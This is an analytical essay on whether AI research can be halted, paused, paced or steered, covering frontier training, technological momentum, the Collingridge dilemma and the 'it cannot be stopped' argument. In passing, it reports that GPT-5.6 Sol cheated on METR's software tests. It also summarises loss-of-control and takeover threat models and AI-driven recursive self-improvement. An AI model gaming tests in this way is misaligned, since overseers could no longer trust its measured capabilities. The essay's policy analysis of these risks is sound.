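# Whether AI research can be halted or slowed, and how learning machines and society might shape each other

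## Halting, slowing and steering AI research

Proposals to restrain research on artificial intelligence (AI) range from a worldwide ban on building more capable systems to a rule that companies wait a few weeks before deploying a new model. The debate became widely known in 2023, when an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of their strongest systems for at least six months. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, both called for slower progress, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

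People usually respond to proposals to halt, slow or steer AI research by saying that it cannot be stopped. This objection is hard to judge because people raise it against very different proposals, including some that would not stop any research. A government may be able to keep a company from switching on a data centre even if it cannot keep a researcher from having an idea. Whether ideas or data centres matter more depends on how companies build AI systems.

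### Making a frontier model

A learning machine is a machine whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A tax calculator that follows written rules is not one, but a spam filter that learns to recognise junk from thousands of sorted messages is, and so is every large AI model on the market. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. A recent example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with a launch date of 17 November 2026 according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

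Making a language model takes specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once, and trillions of words of data, mostly text and computer code. The model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment of a word (a token). The training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any text and has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

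The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or writing software. A checking program or a human rater scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) attributes the model of that name to work on both steps. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that by October 2025 all major general-purpose models went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the year's gains came largely without bigger training runs. A legal limit on only the size of training runs would therefore have allowed much of that year's progress.

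Size still counts for a great deal. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points to more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the observed regularities by which general ability rises with computing power. Engineers measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is

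training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens).

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If a good chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, one chip would finish in about 475 years, and 10,000 chips in about two and a half weeks. The chips can't easily work far apart, because they must pool their corrections before each new step. Companies therefore put them at one site, or a few closely linked ones, with very fast cabling and a large power supply. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, also say that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced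 chips, though they warn that this could change. Such a site is hard to hide, which is why plans to restrain AI research often start with chips.

Running the finished model requires only the prediction step, about two operations per weight per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same invented model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second of one chip's arithmetic. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive or in the memory of a handful of chips. A company with millions of customers still needs large data centres to serve them, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on a single well-equipped machine. Once copies have spread, no authority can realistically recall them, so the claim that "it cannot be stopped" is close to true for that model. The claim is much less convincing for training its successor, which again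 needs the chips, the site and the electricity.

### From an idea to a product

Taking AI from an idea to a product involves four kinds of activity. Research produces ideas and algorithms, and it depends more on people and small experiments than on giant computing sites. Development is the training of a particular model. Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using that model, often before customers see it and sometimes without it ever being released. In a public release, the company gives customers access to the model or, for some models, publishes the weights.

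Internal use has become the contested stage because companies now use their models for AI research, among other jobs. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. It is "full" when no person takes part. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats it as a broad spectrum. At one end, models write routine code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, which no company has reached, models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

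How far along this spectrum the companies are is partly documented. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's internal use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work on their own. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. OpenAI judges that people remain central.

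The evidence from Anthropic points to a larger effect but is harder to check. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share from the public version, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

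### Halt, pause, pacing, steering

A **halt** is an enforced stop to a defined kind of AI research or training, with no fixed end. Barnett and Scher want a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. This sets a condition for resuming, but they think meeting it might take decades, so the moratorium is in practice a halt. It would cover training, internal use and release. Research is harder to control because people can devise an algorithm without 10,000 chips, although testing one at full scale can require that many. Such a halt could not begin tomorrow, because the legal and technical machinery for it, which Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, does not exist. Whether states could build it is a separate question.

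A **pause** is a stop with a stated length or condition for resuming. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Research, internal use and the sale of existing products could have continued. The laboratories did not comply. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI suspended part of its own training for about two weeks after a security incident. So the claim that nobody can stop the work was wrong about one company's own training, although the appeal to the whole industry did fail.

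**Pacing** means slowing the arrival of more capable systems without stopping work on them. The term comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take the time they need to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing does not require AI research to stop, so the claim that nobody can stop it is not an objection. The fair objection is that pacing may provide too little time.

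How much a delay slows AI progress depends on the stage of development it applies to. One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period on internal use, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a markedly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that such a rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied from January 2027 to every improvement in the models. A 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would postpone it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from one group's model, with wide uncertainty, and the group favours a pause. But the large difference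 makes sense, because a delayed training run can still use everything that researchers and their AI agents discover in the meantime.

**Steering** means changing which kinds of AI people build, whatever the speed. For example, Amodei's policy essay proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. A country could keep such weapons out of its police forces even if it could not slow AI research at all. The essay also proposes compulsory tests of large models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), with a government power to block deployment. Such rules mainly affect release, but they also influence development because companies have little reason to train models they cannot sell.

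In practice, these categories overlap. A power to block dangerous models steers research if most models pass and slows it if every model has to wait its turn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for both steering and slowing.

### What the systems can do in late 2026

The most widely used measure of progress is METR's 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon for software tasks was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from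 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in the spring of 2026, reached at least 16 hours. By then the test had few tasks that were hard enough, as only five of its 228 are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat, and METR regards neither figure as reliable. In the full title of METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

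Test tasks are also self-contained and easy to mark, as Lee observes, whereas office tasks depend on other people and on goals that shift halfway through. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a sceptical essay of November 2026, argues from company data that this gap between tests and work is widening. OpenAI's figures give the essay some support. Agents fail slightly more than half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, so their horizon in that setting is well short of 16 hours. Such internal figures are probably the better guide to what companies can hand over to machines today, although the success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

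### The two claims in dispute

Some argue that AI research cannot be stopped because it has so much money, talent and state rivalry behind it. Amodei holds a version of this view, calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though these are separate objections and a person could hold either one alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his earlier description of AI as a "glittering prize" on which civilisation can hardly impose restraints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what the market rewards. Lifland thinks a pause is feasible enough to recommend one as soon as possible, as a first step towards an agreement with China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that only Americans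 observe, and that he should say whether he would want one that bound everybody.

The other claim is that machines and society will from now on develop together, each changing what succeeds in the other. Biologists call this co-evolution when it happens between two populations. The idea that machines evolve goes back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler and, later, the mathematician Alan Turing. Amodei comes close to the claim. He expects AI to reshape economies and governments, and he thinks its risks depend on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it. But he also complains that legislation takes years while models change in months, which would leave one side doing most of the adapting. Barnett and Scher reject the reassuring version of the claim. On the present course, they expect systems that far surpass people and that nobody knows how to control. They think humanity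 will by default lose its influence over events and probably not survive.

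## Technological momentum and how much of it AI research has

Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, used the term technological momentum to explain why some large technologies are hard to redirect. He introduced it in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry and generalised it in a 1994 essay, *Technological Momentum*. He argues that society largely shapes a young technology. As the technology grows, it gathers money, skilled staff, buildings and political allies, and it then shapes society more than society shapes it. Momentum is the resistance to change that builds up during this growth. If AI research already has a lot of momentum, the claim that nobody can stop it becomes more plausible.

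Hughes applies the idea to technological systems, which include machines and the organisations that finance, build and run them. His main example is the Electric Bond and Share Company (EBASCO), which General Electric founded in 1905. EBASCO held shares in many American electricity companies and provided them with finance, management and engineering. Through it, General Electric learned what equipment those companies needed and sold it to them. By the 1920s EBASCO rivalled a large railway in capital and customers, and a profession of electrical engineers had an interest in its growth. A system's environment is whatever its managers do not control. State regulators normally belong to the environment, but Hughes was inclined to count some of them as part of the system if EBASCO greatly influenced their members.

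### From fertiliser to petrol

The 1969 article is about hydrogenation, which here means making liquid fuel by adding hydrogen to coal under high pressure. During the First World War, blockaded Germany desperately needed nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives, so the chemical company BASF built large plants to make them from nitrogen in the air. The process needed high temperatures, high pressures and complex catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction), so BASF had to design very costly equipment and employ people who could run it. After the war, the plants could make far more than the market would buy.

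Carl Bosch, who chaired BASF's managing board and had helped to invent the process, looked for other products that could use the same plant and skills. BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* dates ammonia to 1913, methanol to 1923, and the first tank car of coal petrol from the company's Leuna works to 1927. By then BASF had merged into the IG Farben group. According to Hughes, petrol from coal became BASF's largest research investment of the Weimar years. When the Nazis took power, the government ordered large amounts of it, and in his account momentum carried the company into the regime's drive for economic self-sufficiency.

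Evidence from the post-war trial of IG Farben's managers complicates this account by suggesting that the project was in trouble before the state stepped in. In a transcript held by the Mazal Library, a witness recalls telling a state secretary that Leuna had to limit its petrol output to 100,000 tons for financial reasons. A prosecutor put the losses on hydrogenation up to 1933 at more than 300 million reichsmarks, about half of IG Farben's nominal share capital. The manager he was questioning replied that the true figure was about 150 million, since another party had paid for patents and know-how. According to the judgment of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the economics ministry signed a contract on 14 December 1933 that guaranteed IG Farben a price and a volume of sales. In return, Leuna had to expand to as much as 350,000 tons.

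Momentum seems to explain why the company kept looking for ways to use its plant and people, but not why a customer appeared. The historian Anthony Stranges points out that Germany had virtually no petroleum, and its growing numbers of cars, trucks and aircraft needed fuel. The United States also began building nitrogen plants during the war, with a very large dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to power them, and it too had no use for them afterwards. Henry Ford proposed an industrial complex there, but a coalition of opponents blocked him. In 1933 the dam became the first part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public programme for electricity, flood control and regional development. In both countries the leftover plant attracted projects that suited it, but which project went ahead depended on politics and local need.

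### Momentum, determinism and lock-in

In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) defines technological determinism as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. He rejects it, partly because of the history of London's electricity supply. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single consolidated supply system, while greater London had 65 utilities and 10 different frequencies. British engineers and equipment were as good as anyone's, but since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that tied electricity supply to the boundaries of parishes and counties, some of them medieval. As a result, power was expensive and Londoners used little of it. Determinism has trouble explaining this outcome, but the concept of technological momentum allows for it because it recognizes that laws and values can shape a system, especially while the system is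 young.

Path dependence, a term from economics, means that early choices narrow later ones. *Momentum*, an essay by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, gives the example of the private car in the United States. Americans built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport to suit it, so most of their cities cannot easily go back to trams and buses. The result is lock-in, where switching takes more money or effort than people will spend, even if the alternative is better. A technology can be locked in without growing, like the standard keyboard layout, which nobody needs to lobby for. Technological momentum also includes a push for expansion by people who gain from it.

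AI research probably has both lock-in and momentum. The industry's chips, software and training courses suit models with billions of weights, so a rival approach would start with little suitable equipment and few trained staff. This lock-in to a method mainly matters for steering research. The drive to build more and larger data centres is momentum, which any halt would have to overcome.

### The Collingridge dilemma

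Hughes concludes that people can shape a system most easily before it has acquired political and economic interests. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why they rarely manage to, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies, and ways of introducing them, that people can still correct after they discover a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

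The dilemma is sharper for AI in one respect, because some of the gravest effects people fear, such as a loss of human control, would come from systems nobody has built yet, while investors have already committed the money. A government may act too late if it waits for proof, but if it acts now it has to justify large costs with forecasts. Collingridge's advice still helps to rank the decisions. Publishing the weights of a powerful model is irreversible, so by his standard it calls for more caution than building the data centre that trained it.

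### Money, people and dependence

Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 gives a recent measure of the money behind AI. The company raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $81 billion came from the public offering, one of the largest in history, and $26 billion from a private sale of shares to other companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), more than the $16.3 billion it took in during the first half of the year. The figures for OpenAI are less certain because it has not listed. An unnamed source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) said in October that OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year, and that the company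 projected $70 billion by the end of 2026.

The buyers in Anthropic's private sale included the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, along with Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Some of these companies stand to sell Anthropic chips or computing power that it will buy with their money, much as General Electric sold equipment to the utilities in the EBASCO system. Such ties add momentum because supplier, customer and shareholder all gain from growth. They also spread financial trouble, since a customer that cuts its orders reduces its own investors' sales.

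The listing gives employees a similar interest. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and Khaleej Times expects the listing to make thousands of people millionaires on paper. Ordinary savers will also have a stake, because index funds may buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Anthropic's chief executive, who calls for slower progress, now also answers to all these shareholders.

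Specialised skills also add to momentum, and they can outlast the work that produced them. Hughes writes that when main-line railway construction levelled off in the United States, many of the engineers moved on to city subways and elevated lines. Researchers who could no longer train frontier models might likewise turn to making existing ones cheaper to run or more useful. That would make a halt easier for them to accept, but it would also preserve most of the expertise needed for a restart. Scarce expertise will matter less if AI agents take over more of the research.

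Dependence is harder to measure than money, because revenue doesn't show how well customers would manage without the product. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from Claude Code, a tool for writing software, and a firm that has reorganised its programming around such a tool would find it hard to give up. But The Paypers reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models and said that usage rose, which suggests that some of this use is optional. Claude has been on sale only since 2023, and few places can yet depend on it as an American suburb depends on cars. Moreover, customers rely on existing models, which would keep running under a halt on training new ones.

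### Investors, voters and ageing chips

Momentum of this kind needs continual new money, and in the autumn of 2026 investors became warier. In early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing, and to about $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% on 5 November. Investors worried about debt, whether returns would ever justify the spending, and circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. These doubts had limits, since Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

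A long fall in investment would probably hurt AI research sooner than it would have hurt older systems. The dam at Muscle Shoals had no settled purpose until 1933 but was still valuable then. Chips go out of date within years, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them. Financial trouble could therefore slow frontier training even without a law.

Local opposition can also slow AI research, because a data centre needs land, a grid connection and a great deal of electricity. A business report in Khaleej Times suggests in passing, without analysing the vote, that AI "arguably" helped the Democrats to a large victory in the midterm elections because of scepticism about data centres. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, recounts how apprehensive town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. A town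 without power lines had no electricity, but AI companies can serve a town from a data centre hundreds of miles away, so one town's refusal mostly moves the building somewhere else. A general shortage of power or memory chips would be harder to avoid, because moving a data centre does not create more of either.

### Impossible or only expensive

Hughes writes that momentum "is not irresistible", and his cases suggest that a shock, or pressure on several parts of a system at once, can overcome it. The Great Depression turned the American public against the utility holding companies, and in 1935 Congress barred them from combining utilities that were not physically adjacent. The Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence programme backed by many contractors and members of Congress, lost ground only when the Soviet threat disappeared. After the 1973 oil embargo, American carmakers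 faced higher petrol prices, competition from compact imports, and new laws on pollution and fuel economy all at once, and they moved to smaller and cleaner cars. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds the three later phases in its title to Hughes's scheme, so momentum need not be a system's final state.

Most of these examples are better evidence that a technology can be slowed or steered than that it can be halted. Americans kept using electricity after 1935 and driving after 1973, but the ownership of utilities and the design of cars changed. Nuclear power, which stalled in several countries despite heavy investment, comes closer to a halt.

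A halt on frontier training would probably destroy a large part of Anthropic's market value. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of its first trading day, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, according to The Paypers. That is about 19 to 27 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay such a multiple because they expect rapid growth, presumably much of it from better models. A halt would not necessarily ruin the company, though. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on infrastructure and computing in the third quarter, less than a third of its revenue, and Israel National News reports that its computing costs cover both running models and developing them. It also has salaries and other costs to pay, but it had already reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of the year. Shareholders would have strong reason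 to fight a halt, but the financial loss alone does not make one impossible.

Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences, whether or not it is true. Investors who are sure that no government will halt AI research have no reason to allow for the risk of a halt, and the projects they fund then make a halt more costly.

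Spending on chips also supports deployment more directly than it supports research. The same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. If a government halted frontier training, the owners could switch much of their capacity to serving customers, as BASF switched to methanol and petrol when it could not sell enough nitrogen. The owners want to keep their chips busy, and they need new models only if those bring in more business than the old ones. A halt on training should therefore meet less resistance than a ban on using AI.

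But it would also be easier to undo, because the chips and many of the people would still be there. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Some leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, expected production to end with the war. Instead, between 1945 and 1947, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expanded its uranium plant, found a company to operate its reactors and paid for new laboratories. Hughes believes Groves understood momentum and deliberately built it up so that the production of atomic weapons would continue in peacetime.

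## The argument that AI research cannot be stopped

Momentum makes a halt expensive. The argument that AI research cannot be stopped goes further, because it would apply even if people were willing to pay for a halt. It usually has four premises:

1. More capable AI is technically possible.
2. It gives a large advantage to whoever has it.
3. Enough actors can build it that some of them will.
4. No authority can detect and stop them all.

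None of the premises contains a date, so the conclusion that somebody will build it could mean by 2030 or by 2300. Much of the dispute comes from people who find the argument convincing over centuries and then apply it to the next few years.

### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann had helped to invent the modern computer and advised the American government on nuclear weapons. In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), published in *Fortune* magazine, he argued that industrial societies had long absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading its effects over more territory, and that they were now running out of room on Earth.

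Von Neumann also considered whether governments could ban the most dangerous technologies, and he rejected the idea. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post, reprints most of the essay, including his reasons. He thought the sciences were so intertwined that a ban would work only if it ended all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques lay so close together that any attempt to separate them would probably fail within a decade. The harmful ones also had military uses, so anyone who broke the ban would benefit, and it would have to cover the whole world. But a world that could create an authority strong enough to enforce it would already have settled its conflicts. He also thought that a ban on invention went against the spirit of the industrial age, and that people would accept one only after the disasters had happened.

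This reasoning assumes that a ban has to last, which people who want a halt in order to prepare for advanced AI reject. Von Neumann accepted that military secrecy worked for perhaps five years, and that a few years could matter between rival armies, but he thought the larger dangers needed a lasting separation. Some of his forecasts also proved wrong. He expected people to control the climate within a few decades and then exploit that power, but neither has happened.

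The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated the idea more precisely as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that as general knowledge and instruments improve, even a neglected capability eventually becomes easy enough to develop with very little effort. He says the conjecture could be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people never developed a technology that they could have developed.

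The condition in the conjecture concerns science and technology as a whole, so the conjecture would still apply during a halt on frontier training. Chip design, brain research and ordinary software work would continue and might open another route to the same capability. The conjecture also sets no deadline. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough. The eventual construction supports the conjecture, but a delay of more than 160 years would satisfy almost anyone who wants to slow AI.

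In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism that could drive such a process, which he called military–economic adaptationism. A society may reject a technology for religious or political reasons, but if the technology makes its neighbours richer or better armed, the society risks decline or conquest unless it adopts the technology too. This pressure can spread a technology even if nobody wants that result. Dafoe thought that people's choices can shape a technology over a few years or within one country, but that competition leaves fewer options over centuries and across many states.

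Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that when states compete more intensely, leaders fear attack or coercion and become more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology. Since most countries rely on technology from abroad, this gives more reason to expect a country to copy AI than to expect several countries to insist on inventing it. The argument also implies that the pressure to adopt AI varies, and that an agreement that made states less afraid of each other would weaken it.

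Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 is a recent version of this argument from someone who could act on it. He calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason bears on feasibility, and only if it means that authoritarian states would carry on regardless. The other two are reasons not to want a pause.

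### The premises under criticism

The argument's main critics accept that more capable AI is possible. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes an indefinite limit on the computation used to train AI. He lists 14 human abilities in which AI systems were then weak, and estimates how likely each is to need new methods. His estimate is 30% or less for every ability except sentience, which he thinks a very capable system could do without. These are one person's guesses, but a critic who expected technical problems to soon stop AI from improving would have little reason to propose a limit.

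Critics have more to say against the premise that advanced AI gives its owner a large advantage. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that nobody gains by being first to build a system that kills everyone. If that is the likely outcome, stopping is in each developer's own interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the same view in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people who call the race unstoppable have not understood this danger.

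Aguirre explains why the advantage might disappear even if the machine isn't malicious. Researchers don't know how to make a very capable system reliably adopt its owner's goals. If they learned how, the owner would still have to choose between a system that obeys harmful orders and one that sometimes refuses orders. If one company or country had a perfectly obedient superhuman system, its rivals would see the system as a threat to their existence and try to steal or destroy it. He concludes that competition and human control cannot both last.

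Defenders can reply that a developer only has to believe it will stay in control to keep going, and many do. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for pacing with the words "whoever wins AI wins". Gradual progress also makes the critics' case harder to make, because each new model so far has earned money and given its owner no obvious reason to regret it. Even if the last step would be suicidal, nobody knows which step that is, as Aguirre admits. He could not tell how far past GPT-4 would be safe, which is partly why he proposed a limit near its level, and developers have since gone far beyond that limit.

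The premise that some of many capable actors will build advanced AI could refer to those at the frontier now or to everyone who might have the means in fifty years. There are few actors at the frontier, and Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate it. The number who might have the means in fifty years is unknown but probably large, and Sandberg observes that large groups always contain some outliers. But capable actors may still hold back. Grace points out that people in medical research, genetic engineering and other fields commonly proceed more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. Sandberg adds that bans affect research and commerce more than the use of a technology, because most researchers work openly in organisations that try to obey the law and need funding.

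Whether an authority could detect and stop every project depends on what it has to look for. Sandberg compared past bans and found that none was completely effective, but that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one body can decide and enforce. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions, because its data centres are easy to see but demand is very strong and several governments would have to agree.

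Von Neumann's objection that nobody can separate useful from harmful techniques is serious for AI, since the same chips serve both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a ban can be narrow. It could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone, because most people don't own dozens of top-end AI chips. They compare this to uranium enrichment, which governments control even though private companies could profit from it. A rule about scale avoids some of von Neumann's problem, because inspectors wouldn't need to judge whether an idea is dangerous, but they would still have to tell whether a large data centre was serving customers or training a new model. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that better ways to check would let more activities continue.

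### For ever, for ten years, or alone

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, and each depends on different premises.

The claim that **nobody can prevent advanced AI forever** needs the least support. It requires only that the technology is possible, that someone will eventually want to build it, and that every authority will fail at some point. The technology need not offer a large advantage, since a small group with a modest motive could build it once it became cheap. A ban with a 2% chance of breaking down each year, for example, would probably last a decade but almost certainly not forever. Its chance of surviving n years is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for ten years, 36% for fifty and 2% for two hundred.

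Yudkowsky and Soares accept this conclusion, writing in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that AI progress probably cannot be stopped completely because researchers would eventually find much more efficient methods or some rogue actor would evade the ban. They want a halt lasting several decades, during which biotechnology might produce people intelligent enough to make the transition to superhuman AI safely on the first attempt. Their plan is speculative, but it shows that a person can accept the completion conjecture and still support a halt.

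Sandberg gives a more general reason for delay. Even if people eventually develop every technology, the order in which they do so can change how much harm the technologies do. He points out that vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages, which would have prevented the massive epidemics in the Americas. Similarly, delaying AI could be worthwhile if people used the time to develop better safeguards.

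The claim that nobody can delay advanced AI by ten years needs stronger premises. The technology must be within reach during that decade, the incentive to build it must be strong now, and there must be capable builders whom no authority can find or stop in time. The last premise looks doubtful at present, because frontier training takes thousands of advanced chips in a few places, but it could become more plausible within the decade. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today could be done in the same time with about ten chips after ten years. Inspectors could hardly watch every office with ten chips, even if they could watch every site with 10,000.

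A halt that also covered research on algorithms would slow this decline, but would require much more intrusive control. Aguirre's limit does not deal with the problem. He expects better algorithms to produce considerably more capable systems with the same amount of training computation, and counts this as a benefit.

The claim that **one country or company cannot delay advanced AI alone** requires only that another capable developer is close behind and wants to continue, whether or not an authority could stop everybody. According to WPXI, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On these figures, if the leading company stopped, its rivals would pass it within months. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would reach the present American level in 6 to 12 months, provided they kept up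 their pace without new American work to learn from.

This is the best supported of the three claims, although it is slightly overstated because even one actor's delay takes some time to cancel out. It also does not follow that all developers acting together could not delay for ten years. Chinese competition does not show that a worldwide agreement is impossible without a separate argument that China would refuse or cheat. Some evidence also suggests that a company can afford a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that it would postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

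### Whether slowing would be wrong even if it were possible

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats whether restraint is feasible and whether it is desirable as the two hard questions. They need separate answers because evidence about one often has little bearing on the other. For example, easier inspection of data centres would make a halt more feasible without making it more desirable. If a new model produced a cure for cancer, a halt would become less desirable, but inspections would be no harder.

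The most direct objection to slowing down is that more people would die. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In his September essay, he recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure. Aguirre answers that people can have nearly all the benefits they want without superhuman general systems. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Soares would also exempt medical AI from a ban, provided it had oversight and did not become dangerously general.

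Aguirre was probably too optimistic in saying that so little would be lost. Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of what the two leading companies can do in 2026. This suggests that some scientific gains come from models far beyond Aguirre's proposed limit.

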